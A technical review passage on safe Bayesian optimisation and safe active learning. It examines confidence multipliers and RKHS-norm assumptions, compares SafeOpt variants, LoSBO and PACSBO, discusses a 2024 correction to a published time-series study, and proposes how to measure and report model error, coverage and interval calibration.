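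The task was also easier than learning a real heating network. The "true" system was itself a neural network, and the learning controller already had an exact copy of everything except the output layer. Its model therefore had exactly the right form, and it had only 14 parameters to estimate. For a real heating network, the model's form would be only approximately right, and measurements in one part of the safe region would be a less reliable guide to the rest.

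## Checks and corrections of published results

Some of the trials above, including those of GoSafeOpt and the engine simulations of Tebbe and colleagues, had more unsafe measurements than their confidence levels implied. Researchers can rarely tell from a single trial whether the cause is bad luck, a wrong assumption or a mistake in the evaluation. They can find out more by running a published method thousands of times on functions they know, or by rechecking their own results. Both happened in 2024, when one group tested the usual confidence multiplier and another corrected an influential paper on safe active learning.

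### A confidence multiplier fixed at 2

SafeOpt's theorem requires a β far too large for practical use, so programmers usually replace it with a constant. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues list published implementations that use 2, 3 and 4, and test how reliable 2 is.

They generated 100 functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they created 10,000 datasets, each with 100 inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. They fitted a GP with the kernel that had generated the function, a squared exponential with a lengthscale of 0.14. Then they checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the GP's mean over the whole interval. On average, a function left this band in 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

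The standard deviation of the counts, 3,882, is large because the functions differ greatly in how often they leave the band. If every function had the same 27 per cent chance of leaving it, the standard deviation would be only about 45. The maximum for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average is about 4,450. Since 3,882 is close to that maximum, most functions must have left the band either in almost every dataset or in almost none.

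The choice of inputs probably explains most of this. The data cover only a quarter of the interval on which Fiedler and colleagues checked the band. A few lengthscales away from the data, the band runs from −2 to 2 regardless of the readings. A function that rises to 3 at x = −1.5 leaves the band in all 10,000 datasets, and a norm of 10 permits values as high as 10. The 27 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on how often the functions exceed 2 where there are no data, and is a poor estimate of how often the band fails between measurements.

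Safe exploration also has to predict beyond its data, but a wrong band is dangerous only if it leads the algorithm to certify an unsafe input. At x = −1.5 the lower edge of the band is −2, so with a threshold near zero the algorithm would not measure there, even if the band is wrong. It could certify an unsafe input just beyond the data, where the lower edge can still be above the threshold after the function has dropped below it.

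Fiedler and colleagues therefore also counted unsafe measurements. They ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on one function 10,000 times from random safe starting points, with a threshold slightly below the function's average and a valid Lipschitz constant. At least one measurement was unsafe in 2,862 runs, or 28.62 per cent. Across all 100 functions, they reported the same 28.62 per cent as the highest rate and an average of 3.95 per cent.

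Even the worst case is compatible with the 2.3 per cent risk that β = 2 nominally allows at each measurement. If the runs had 20 measurements, as in the paper's later experiments, the union bound would allow violations in up to 46 per cent of runs. It is therefore a mistake to treat β = 2 as a guarantee for a whole run. SafeOpt's theorem gives such a guarantee only with the β it prescribes.

### The valid bound and the norm it needs

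Fiedler and colleagues recommend a more recent formula for β. For Gaussian noise with a known variance τ², it is

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/τ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here B is an upper bound on the safety function's RKHS norm, K is the table of correlations among the measured inputs, and δ is the permitted risk for the whole run. The formula replaces the maximum information gain with the information gained from the inputs actually measured, which a program can calculate directly.

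In the worked example, the determinant after the single seed measurement is 101. With δ = 0.01, the square root is 3.72. A function that reaches 1.0 has a norm of at least 1, so the smallest possible B is 1, which gives a multiplier of 4.72. The certified set extends 0.18 from the seed, compared with 0.46 for β = 2. With B = 10, the multiplier is 13.72 and even the seed input fails the test. Its mean is 0.99 and its standard deviation is 0.10, which gives a cautious estimate of −0.37. The algorithm therefore cannot certify anything beyond the seed data.

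This happened often when Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with the formula and δ = 0.01 on their 100 functions, all with a true norm of 10.

| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
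| B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With the true norm, SafeOpt had no violation in a million runs, but almost a third of the runs never began exploring. Doubling the assumed norm raised that share to more than two thirds. When the assumed norm was too low, the average share of unsafe runs was still below the permitted 1 per cent, but for the worst function it was 13 times that limit.

The last column gives the value of the recommended input as a share of the best possible value, both measured from the threshold. This share drops by only 12 percentage points between B = 2.5 and B = 20, although the proportion of runs that fail to start rises by 65 percentage points. The drop is small because every run began in the safe interval that contains the function's maximum, where even the starting point can be a good solution. For active learning, however, a run that never starts is a complete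 failure, because the algorithm learns almost nothing beyond the seed data.

#### Why users cannot know the norm

The norm depends on the whole function, including the parts the algorithm has not measured. Suppose the safety function is a single kernel-shaped bump of height 1 at x = 0. Its norm is 1. Adding a second bump of height 3 at x = 10 raises the norm to √10, or about 3.2, but hardly changes any reading near 0.

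Mathematicians have several formulas for the norm, but these either require the function's exact values or give only lower bounds when evaluated at finitely many inputs. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive an upper bound from what they usually know about a system.

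A correct norm is also not enough if the kernel is wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a lengthscale four times too long but left the norm at 10. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are well above the permitted 1 per cent.

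### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

One response is to stop using the GP for safety decisions. Fiedler and colleagues do this in Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). The user supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at an input x, the algorithm certifies every input x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ T

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′, so the true value at x′ is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′). If L and E are valid, every measurement is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The GP still determines which of the certified inputs to measure, so a poor β can slow exploration but cannot make it unsafe.

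With a reading of 1.0, L = 1, E = 0.2 and T = 0, the rule certifies every input within 0.8 of the measured one. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise limit in their experiments. This avoids false alarms, in which noise pushes the reading at a safe input below the threshold. But because a reading can exceed the true value by at most E/2, a measured input can certify its neighbours only if its true value is at least E/2 above the threshold, however often the algorithm measures there. Like SafeOpt's expansion rule, the method cannot cross an unsafe gap.

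On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018 per cent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90 per cent, higher than that of any version of SafeOpt in the table. The conditions were favourable because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, added 10 per cent, and knew the noise limit exactly. They did not test LoSBO with an L that was too low. They have not proved that it explores everything it could reach, and they suspect that for some functions it does not.

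Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that Lipschitz constants are usually unknown too, and difficult to estimate. Fiedler and colleagues reply that an engineer can sometimes derive the Lipschitz constant L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and has to judge case by case whether the assumption is reasonable. The advantage of L is its physical meaning. An engineer may know how fast a pressure can rise when a valve opens, but nobody has comparable experience with RKHS norms.

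### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO still uses the norm but estimates it during the run. After each measurement, it generates random functions that fit the readings so far to within the noise, and calculates their norms. Its estimate B must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. A neural network trained on artificial functions provides the first estimate, which the algorithm raises if it is below this minimum. In an example with a true norm of 1, the minimum fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

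The guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the random functions vary too little. Safe exploration always begins with few measurements, so the estimate is least reliable when the algorithm first leaves the seed data.

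In one test, Tokmak and colleagues deliberately made the random functions too smooth for a target with a norm of 2. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 0.4 took unsafe measurements. However, they note that when the random functions are too smooth, the guarantee loses its value and safety depends on the neural network's prediction.

#### A high quantile instead of the average

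Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the true function's norm using a high quantile of the norms of random functions. With their settings, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions and may discard nearly 80 of those with the largest norms. The estimate is the highest remaining norm or the neural network's prediction, whichever is higher. If the true function is another draw from the same distribution, then with 99 per cent confidence, the probability that its norm exceeds the estimate is at most 10 per cent.

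Unlike the PACSBO paper, this one proves that the whole algorithm is safe with a stated probability. Estimating the norm weakens the guarantee. With a known norm, a SafeOpt run can be guaranteed safe with 99 per cent probability, but here the probability is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent.

They tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for only two of them. The conditions were easier than in safe exploration in two ways:

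- The inputs came from the whole domain, whereas a safe algorithm has data only from the part it has certified.
- The test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the random functions that the algorithm generates, so they suited the assumption of a common distribution.

Tokmak and colleagues partly address the lack of data from uncertified areas by estimating a separate norm for each of several small cubes around the measured inputs. A steep drop in one area no longer makes the algorithm more cautious in a smooth area elsewhere, but the assumption about the random functions must hold in every cube.

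They also compared the method with SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt did not find the optimum in the available time when the assumed norm was 25, and it took unsafe measurements when the assumed norm was 1. The new method found the optimum without a safety violation.

#### Sampling whole functions

The latest version, in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), no longer uses the norm. It assumes that the user can generate random functions from the same distribution as the unknown one, given the data. At each input, the uncertainty band runs from the lowest to the highest value among these functions. For an example with 1,000 candidate inputs, a standard theorem requires 21,338 random functions. A newer theorem, which takes into account how many functions determine the band, requires 674.

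This method can handle functions with sudden jumps, which most GP kernels cannot represent, but its guarantee applies to one measurement at a time. In the experiments, each measurement had to be safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent, so after ten measurements the union bound on the risk of any unsafe measurement in the run reaches 100 per cent and no longer limits that risk.

Tokmak and colleagues point out a weakness that this approach shares with the two earlier ones. The probability covers the random choice of the unknown function as well as the noise, so the guarantee holds on average over many functions but need not hold for a particular one, such as the function describing an engineer's only engine. In Fiedler and colleagues' test with β = 2, 3.95 per cent of runs were unsafe on average across the functions, but for one function the rate was 28.62 per cent.

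All three methods tuned a controller for a real pendulum without a violation, in 15, 30 and 20 trials respectively. If the trials are independent and equally risky, even 30 trials without a violation rule out only violation rates above 9.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

### The 2024 correction of the time-series experiments

The other re-examination concerns safe active learning itself. In 2018, Zimmer and colleagues published their method for planning whole ramps of settings, with three experiments. In 2024 they released the code and a corrected version of the paper, which changes Theorem 2, as described earlier, and replaces the plots for two of the experiments.

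The experiment whose plots did not change uses a toy function with two inputs, (x₁ − 2)² + (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 2) + (x₂ − 2)². The safety function has a similar shape, with a maximum of 1 at (5, 5) and a threshold of 0. The algorithm starts with 10 safe ramps of five points each, and its certified set then grows as in the earlier two-dimensional illustration. Both versions of the paper list a standard deviation of 1 for the noise in the safety readings. With that much noise, about one reading in six would look unsafe even at the safest point. The next experiment uses 0.01, so the higher figure may be a misprint.

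The second experiment uses a simulated time-series model whose output depends on the current and previous values of two inputs. It also starts with 10 ramps, and the kernel settings stay fixed. The third uses the high-pressure fuel system with its limit of 18 MPa. It starts with 25 ramps around a point that an expert considered safe, then adds 250 planned ramps, and the algorithm refits its kernel as it goes. A ramp stops early if the pressure exceeds the limit. Zimmer and colleagues ran each of these two experiments five times.

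For comparison, they tested a method that picks ramps at random and runs the first one that passes the same safety test. Both methods therefore accept the same predicted risk, so the comparison isolates the value of choosing informative ramps.

In the 2024 version, Zimmer and colleagues state that the plots for the time-series model "contained inconsistencies", as did both the evaluation and the plots for the fuel system. They print the old plots beside the new ones but do not explain the inconsistencies. The corrected version keeps the original conclusion that the algorithm reduces the RMSE and learns the safe region faster than random selection.

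#### What "coverage" counts

A method that learns the safe region faster does not necessarily certify more of it. Zimmer and colleagues measure "coverage" by drawing 1,000 random ramps for the time-series model and 2,000 for the fuel system, then counting the points on these ramps that the safety model classifies correctly. Like the classification score of Tebbe and colleagues, this measure weights correctly identified safe and unsafe points equally and includes no safety margin.

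In the time-series experiment, about 22 per cent of the domain is safe if one ignores the terms for how fast the inputs change. With evenly spread test points, a model that classified every point as unsafe would have a "coverage" of 78 per cent and a safe coverage of zero. The algorithm starts close to this, because Zimmer and colleagues give the safety model a prior mean of −2 so that it classifies unexplored areas as unsafe.

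#### A permitted risk of 0.8

The correction also changes the safety level for the fuel system. The permitted risk is 0.5 per ramp in the 2018 caption. The 2024 caption reads "0.5 0.8", where 0.8 apparently replaces 0.5.

At a permitted risk of 0.8, the algorithm may run a ramp that has a 79 per cent probability of being unsafe under its model. For single-point measurements, this risk corresponds to a β of −0.84, so an input can pass even if the best guess for its safety value is below the threshold. If all 250 ramps carried the full permitted risk, 200 of them would be unsafe on average. By comparison, when Zimmer and colleagues removed the safety test from the time-series experiment, slightly more than 40 per cent of the ramps were unsafe.

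The limit of 0.8 still has some effect because the prior is pessimistic. With a prior mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, an unexplored input has a 97.7 per cent probability of being unsafe under the model, so the algorithm cannot jump to a distant part of the domain. How far it can move from its data depends strongly on the permitted risk, as the table shows for a single noise-free safety reading of 0.9, a squared exponential kernel and a threshold of 0.

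| Permitted risk | Multiplier β | Reach from the measured input, in lengthscales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 3.54 | 0.24 |
| 0.023 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | −0.84 | 1.30 |

The first row gives the level that Theorem 1 requires for a 5 per cent risk over 250 measurements. At 0.8, the algorithm can reach more than five times as far in one step, which in seven dimensions gives it a far larger choice of inputs. It can then measure near many test points that the stricter level would exclude, which tends to lower the RMSE.

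An error curve therefore means little without the safety level used to obtain it. Zimmer and colleagues helpfully also plot the error and the share of unsafe ramps against the permitted risk. But their main comparison for the fuel system uses a permitted risk of 0.8, so it does not show how accurate the model would be after 250 ramps at 0.0002. It also does not show that choosing informative ramps would beat random selection by as much at the stricter level, where both methods would have to choose from a narrow strip around the existing data.

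## Measuring and reporting error on the safe region

An error figure also depends on which inputs it averages over. "Error on the safe region" could mean the error over the true safe region, the reachable part of it, the inputs currently certified as safe, or only the sampled inputs. These figures can differ severalfold for the same model.

Suppose f in the worked example has the same kernel and noise as the safety function. If the kernel is right, the expected RMSE over a set of inputs after the measurements at 0 and 0.45 is the square root of the model's average variance over that set.

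| Inputs | Expected RMSE |
|---|---|
| The two sampled inputs | 0.10 |
| Certified set, −0.55 to 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Reachable safe region, about −2 to 3 | 0.69 |
| True safe region, −2 to 3 and 8 to 10 | 0.79 |

The last figure measures how well a method achieves the goal of safe active learning. The figure for the reachable region is a fairer test of the acquisition rule, because the rule cannot reduce the error between 8 and 10. But methods that certify inputs differently have different reachable regions, so this figure can't be used to compare them.

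### Splitting the error by coverage

Let c be the safe coverage, e₁ the RMSE over the truly safe inputs that the model has certified, and e₂ the RMSE over the rest of the true safe region. Because the mean squared error is an average over inputs, it splits exactly:

RMSE² = c·e₁² + (1 − c)·e₂²

The first term cannot be negative, so

RMSE ≥ √(1 − c) · e₂

This is a lower bound on the error over the true safe region, however well the algorithm learns f where it can measure. If e₂ is 1, the bound is 0.71 at 50 per cent coverage and 0.32 at 90 per cent, and an RMSE of 0.1 requires at least 99 per cent coverage. Irreducible uncertainty usually keeps e₂ well above zero.

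In the worked example, the certified set contributes about 1 per cent of the total squared error. If the model learned f perfectly on that set and nothing changed elsewhere, the RMSE over the true safe region would fall by less than 0.01.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two methods learn the same function. Method A certifies half of the true safe region and learns the function well there. Method B certifies 90 per cent of the true safe region but is less accurate over the part it certifies.

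| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe coverage | 50% | 90% |
| RMSE on its own certified part | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| RMSE on the rest of the safe region | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RMSE on the whole safe region | 0.71 | 0.37 |

A has half the error of B when each method is tested on its own certified part, but about twice the error of B on the whole safe region. B has the lower error on the whole region whenever the error outside the certified parts is above 0.28.

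B may even be more accurate than A on the half that A certified. B's RMSE of 0.2 over its certified part could come from an RMSE of 0.08 on A's half and 0.29 on the 40 per cent of the region that only B certified, where A's error is 1.0. B would then be better than A on both parts and equal to it on the last tenth, but would still have the higher RMSE on certified inputs, because its average includes inputs that A never certified.

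### Curves on a growing set

The same effect can distort the error curve of a single run. For example, the algorithm might have certified 30 per cent of the true safe region after 20 measurements and 70 per cent after 40.

| Part of the true safe region | RMSE after 20 measurements | RMSE after 40 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by measurement 20 (30%) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Certified between 20 and 40 (40%) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
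| Not yet certified (30%) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Current certified part | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Whole safe region | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The model has improved in every part, but the error on the current certified set has tripled because the set now includes harder inputs. The curve can also fall when the model has learned nothing. If a refit shortens the lengthscale, the certified set may lose its least accurate inputs, which lowers the average error over the rest.

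A fixed test set drawn from the true safe region avoids both problems. Li and colleagues use test points from that whole region, and note that this partly explains why methods that cannot reach all of it have higher errors.

Drawing new test points at every iteration adds random jumps to the measured RMSE. With 50 random test points, about five fall in the tenth of the region that method B has not certified, but three or seven would not be unusual. B's measured RMSE would be 0.31 with three such points and 0.42 with seven, for the same model.

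### Choices that change the number

Uniformly spread test points give every safe input the same importance. But an engine runs at some settings far more often than at others, so an engineer may prefer to weight the test points by expected use. This can reverse the ranking again. Suppose 99 per cent of the use falls on inputs that both methods have certified, and each method's error is constant across the inputs it has certified. The weighted RMSE is then 0.14 for A and 0.22 for B. Either weighting can be reasonable, but researchers should choose one before they see the results.

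Noise in the test values also adds to the measured error. If the true RMSE is e and the noise has standard deviation τ, the RMSE against noisy readings is √(e² + τ²). With τ = 0.1, a drop in true RMSE from 0.10 to 0.05 appears as a drop from 0.14 to 0.11. A simulator can supply noise-free test values. On a real system, researchers can repeat test measurements and average them, or subtract a known noise variance from the mean squared error.

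Noise affects the safety labels too. If q is 0.05 above the threshold at some input and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single reading wrongly labels the input unsafe 31 per cent of the time. A correct certificate of safety would then count towards the false-safe rate. Li and colleagues determine the true safe region from noise-free values, except in their largest engine dataset, which has only noisy ones.

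An average can hide a small region with large errors. If the error is 0.05 on 99 per cent of the safe region and 1.0 on the rest, the RMSE is only 0.11. The largest error on the test set reveals the problem only if a test point lies in the bad region. If none of 300 random test points has an error above some limit, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that errors above that limit affect at most 1 per cent of the safe region.

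#### Scaling, refits and the best iteration

Some studies divide the RMSE by the spread of the outputs to make it comparable across problems. *The Range of Cumulative XUV Flux on GJ 1132 b* (Barnes, do Amaral and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the standard deviation of the training outputs. In safe active learning, this standard deviation may grow as the algorithm reaches more extreme conditions. If it doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 while the RMSE stays at 0.3, the scaled error falls from 60 to 30 per cent even though the predictions have not improved. Dividing by the standard deviation of a fixed set of test values avoids this.

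The same paper shows why a study should report the whole error curve. Barnes and colleagues estimate how much high-energy radiation a planet has received from its star. Each simulation of the star takes about five seconds, so they train a GP to stand in for the simulator and use active learning, with no safety limit, to choose further simulations. They tried five training setups and tested each on 500 held-out simulations.

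| Initial simulations | Iterations between refits | Best scaled error | Final scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 9.00% | 96.64% |
| 1,500 | 50 | 2.63% | 2.73% |
| 1,500 (noise also fitted) | 10 | 4.21% | 4.27% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 2.38% | 13.24% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 2.38% | 2.41% |

A scaled error near 100 per cent is about as bad as always predicting the average output. Barnes and colleagues attribute the failure in the first setup to sparse data and a lengthscale that became too long. The two setups with 3,000 initial simulations have the same best error, but the one with more frequent refits ends with more than five times the error of the other. The final error is a less misleading summary than the best error, because someone running the algorithm on a real system would need a test set to identify the best iteration.

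In safe active learning, refitting the model can also change which inputs it certifies as safe, so readers need to know when refits happened. The corrected time-series paper by Zimmer and colleagues gives two schedules for what is apparently the same fuel-system model: hyperparameter updates after every iteration in the main text, and after every tenth iteration in the appendix.

### The bias of judging a model on points it chose

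Estimating the error from the run's own measurements avoids the need for a separate test set, but the estimate is biased. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) distinguishes two sources of this bias. Overfitting bias arises because the model already fits the measurements it was trained on. After the first measurement in the worked example, the prediction at the seed differs from the measured value by only 0.01, whatever the function does elsewhere. Statistical bias arises because the algorithm did not choose its inputs at random, and it would remain even if the model had never used the measurements.

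Statistical bias can raise or lower the error estimate. *Active Testing* (2021) points out that testing a model where it is least certain will probably overestimate its error, because these points tend to be harder than average. In safe active learning, this is true only relative to the certified set. In the worked example, the most uncertain certified input has a standard deviation of 0.37, which is well above the certified set's RMSE of 0.20 but less than half the true safe region's RMSE of 0.79, because the hardest inputs in that region cannot be sampled.

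#### Correcting the estimate with weights

Farquhar and colleagues remove the statistical bias by weighting the errors. Suppose an evaluator has a pool of N test inputs and measures M of them, choosing one at a time at random but favouring some over others. Let p be the probability with which the evaluator chose the m-th input from those still left in the pool. The squared error at that input then receives the weight

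v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)·p) − 1)

If all remaining inputs are equally likely to be chosen, p is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Inputs that the evaluator favours get a weight below 1, and the others get a weight above 1. The mean weighted error is then correct on average over many repetitions.

With a single measurement, the weight is 1/(N·p). For example, if method B has a squared error of 0.04 on 90 of 100 test inputs and 1 on the other 10, the true average is 0.136. An evaluator who suspects that those 10 inputs have large errors gives them half of the total probability. Without weights, the estimate would average 0.52. With weights of 0.2 for the suspected inputs and 1.8 for the rest, it averages 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.04 = 0.136.

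The weighted estimate is also more precise than one from uniform sampling. Its standard deviation is 0.064, compared with 0.29 for a single input chosen uniformly, so uniform sampling would need about 20 measurements to match it. This is the idea behind *Active Testing*, which derives rules for choosing test points and reports much more precise estimates than uniform sampling gives for the same number of labels.

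#### Inputs that nobody may measure

The correction works only if every input in the pool has some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that if some inputs are excluded, the expected estimate equals the true average minus 1/N times the sum of the errors at those inputs. This is the same as counting the error at every excluded input as zero.

This is the situation in safe exploration when the pool covers the whole safe region but the evaluator may measure only certified inputs.

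| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True RMSE on the whole safe region | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| RMSE from the weighted estimate, on average | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The weighted estimate is a tenth of the true error for method A and about half the true error for method B, so A ranks first under this estimate. The method with lower coverage benefits more because the estimate treats more of that method's errors as zero.

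The standard loop is a further obstacle because it always chooses the single most uncertain certified input, so every other input has zero probability of being chosen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly at random with a small probability at each step. In safe active learning, those random choices would have to come from the certified set. They would allow an unbiased estimate of the error on that set as long as the set doesn't change and the readings stay out of the training data. Farquhar and colleagues note that the bias returns if the excluded inputs vary between iterations.

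#### A guarantee despite adaptive sampling

Weighting estimates the error, while Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on it in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*. Their simulated drone has to overtake another drone and reach a gate without breaking any constraints, and a model predicts which starting states lead to success. Most statistical guarantees require independent test points, but their algorithm chooses each state to check based on the earlier ones.

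The algorithm starts with a pool of 4,000 random states whose outcomes are unknown and a separate calibration set of 112 random states with simulated outcomes. At each step, it checks the state in the pool where the model is most likely to be wrong, according to a score, and then updates the model. It uses the calibration set to measure how far the scores are from the model's actual errors and adjusts the scores accordingly. It stops when no remaining state has a high adjusted score. The bound is tighter if the algorithm stops after fewer checks.

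When two state variables can vary, the bound implies with 90 per cent confidence that the model misclassifies at most about 10 per cent of states. Eight of these percentage points allow for errors in the scores. With four variables, the bound is about 21 per cent.

The bound applies to states drawn the same way as the pool and the calibration set. Deglurkar and colleagues could draw both from the whole region they studied because a simulated crash does no harm. On a physical system, the calibration states would have to be certified as safe in advance, and the bound would cover only the certified set.

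### Interval calibration

The model's standard deviations need to be tested separately, because the algorithm uses them to decide which inputs to certify. A common test is to measure the interval coverage, which is the share of test values that lie within the model's 95 per cent intervals, μ ± 1.96σ. If the coverage is well below 95 per cent, the model is overconfident.

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, report this alongside an unusually full set of measures. They start from a known linear model of a system and use a GP to learn what the linear model leaves out. Besides the RMSE and interval coverage, they report the average predicted standard deviation, the size of the certified set, the number of violations and the computing time. For a simulated system with two state variables, the results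 include:

| Iteration | Size of certified set | RMSE | Interval coverage | Average predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,993 | 1.113 | 37% | 0.177 |
| 4 | 4,958 | 0.233 | 100% | 0.117 |
| 7 | 5,095 | 0.097 | 100% | 0.084 |
| 10 | 5,076 | 0.029 | 100% | 0.052 |
| 12 | 5,098 | 0.029 | 100% | 0.052 |

They summarize calibration as the absolute difference between the interval coverage and 95 per cent, which falls from 0.58 to 0.05, and conclude that the predicted variance now aligns well with the actual errors. But the final 0.05 comes from a coverage of 100 per cent, so the intervals are too wide. A coverage of 90 per cent would also give 0.05, but the model would then be overconfident and might certify unsafe inputs. Reporting the coverage itself distinguishes the two cases.

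For the first three iterations, the RMSE was more than six times the average predicted standard deviation, so the safety certificates relied on an overconfident model. Tonini and colleagues observed no violations in the 12 iterations. If the iterations are independent and equally risky, this result rules out only violation rates above 22 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

#### Accuracy and calibration can disagree

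Tonini and colleagues also compared kernels on the same data. The squared exponential kernel had an RMSE of 0.23, but its 95 per cent intervals contained only 34 per cent of the test values. The Matérn-5/2 kernel had a higher RMSE of 0.38 and a coverage of 74.5 per cent. Someone choosing between them by RMSE alone would pick the one that is more dangerous for certifying inputs. (A quadratic kernel did best on both measures, but the true function was quadratic.)

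An overall coverage figure can hide differences between parts of the domain. If 90 per cent of the test points lie in the certified set and have 99 per cent coverage, while the rest have 59 per cent, the overall coverage is exactly 95 per cent. In a simulation of three connected water tanks, Tonini and colleagues reported coverage separately for each tank and found 99.6, 54.3 and 97.1 per cent with the squared exponential kernel. The separate figures show that the model of the second tank is overconfident.

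If the test values are noisy readings, the intervals must also include the noise. The standard deviation used should be √(σ² + τ²), where σ is the model's standard deviation for the function and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, a 95 per cent interval that leaves out the noise contains only 62 per cent of the readings, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

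Tonini and colleagues suggest widening the intervals by a constant factor until they contain at least 95 per cent of held-out values. This makes certification more cautious, but if all the held-out points are in the certified set, the factor may be too small for inputs just outside that set, where the widening matters most.

### When the true safe region is unknown

Researchers can measure the error on the certified set without knowing the true safe region. They take extra measurements at randomly chosen certified inputs and keep them out of the training data. With 20 such measurements, the estimated RMSE is typically off by about 16 per cent. If the certified set grows later, they need new random measurements from the added part.

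Researchers who map soil or vegetation from scattered field sites have a similar problem, because an error estimated at the sites applies only to places with similar conditions, which they call the area of applicability. In safe active learning, a GP's standard deviation can help mark out such an area. If the held-out inputs all have predicted standard deviations below 0.4, their average error is poor evidence about the error at an input where the standard deviation is 0.9.

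For uncertified inputs, researchers can report the model's predictions if they label them as predictions. They can start by dividing these inputs into two groups. An input is ruled out if μ + βσ is below the threshold, and undecided otherwise.

Suppose a run ends with 423 certified candidates, 250 ruled out and 327 undecided. If the model has classified the certified and ruled-out candidates correctly, at most 750 candidates are safe, so the safe coverage is at least 423/750, or 56 per cent. Suppose also that the RMSE on held-out certified inputs is 0.09 after subtracting the noise, and that the predicted standard deviations of the undecided candidates have a root mean square of 0.85. The split formula gives a predicted RMSE of about 0.57 over all candidates that could be safe.

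This prediction depends on the model being well calibrated where nobody has tested it. A report on the run should therefore also state what the researchers did not assess, for example: "We measured the error only on certified settings. We do not know how many of the 327 undecided settings are safe, or how accurate the model is there."

### A reporting template

If the true safe region is known, the following measures describe each iteration:

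- the RMSE on a fixed test set from the true safe region, preferably with noise-free values
- the RMSE on the certified part of the same test set
- the safe coverage
- the false-safe rate
- the number of violations so far
- the interval coverage, separately for certified and uncertified safe inputs
- any hyperparameter updates and their effect on the lengthscales

For the study as a whole, researchers should also report the value of β or the permitted risk, the number of runs, what differed between them, and the spread of the results. They should include runs that failed.

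Recent studies report only parts of this.

| Study | Error | Reach | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RMSE over the true safe region | Correctly certified area as a share of all candidates | 25 or 50 for each synthetic problem |
| Tonini and colleagues | RMSE, not split by safety | Size of the certified set | One value per iteration, no spread |
| Deglurkar and colleagues | Misclassified states on a grid | States wrongly left out of the predicted set | 10 seeds, successful ones only |
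| Barnes and colleagues | Best and final error on held-out simulations | No safety limit | Five training setups |
| *Active Learning of Flows* | Reduction in RMSE over the whole domain | No safety limit | Quartiles over 15 kernel settings |

Li and colleagues come closest to following the template. They also report the area wrongly certified as safe, and they refitted the models on their largest dataset only every 50 measurements. They do not report error separately for the certified region, so a reader cannot tell how much of a method's error comes from poor coverage and how much from poor learning where it could measure. The "coverage" that Zimmer and colleagues report cannot be used for the template's coverage line because it also counts correctly classified unsafe points.

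*Active Learning of Flows* reports only how much the RMSE fell from start to end. In its first experiment, the RMSE starts at 13.4, so the best reduction of 13.31 leaves an error of 0.09. In the other two experiments, the algorithms receive some measurements in advance, which changes the starting error. Without that starting value, readers can't tell from the best reduction of 10.60 how accurate the final model was.

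Deglurkar and colleagues count a seed as a failure if the algorithm needs more than 70 iterations, and they leave failures out of the comparison. In safe active learning, this could hide the runs that matter most. If 18 of 20 runs end with an RMSE of 0.40 and the other two never leave the seed area and end at 0.95, the average is 0.46. Leaving out the two failures lowers it to 0.40, and readers would not learn that one run in ten failed. Reporting the average of all 20 runs with its standard error of 0.04 would not show this either, so a plot of all 20 values is better.

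#### An invented run

The following run has 1,000 candidates, of which 600 are truly safe. The test set contains noise-free values at all 600. The algorithm uses β = 2 and starts with ten seed measurements. The researchers refit both models once, after measurement 50. They report interval coverage for the certified part only.

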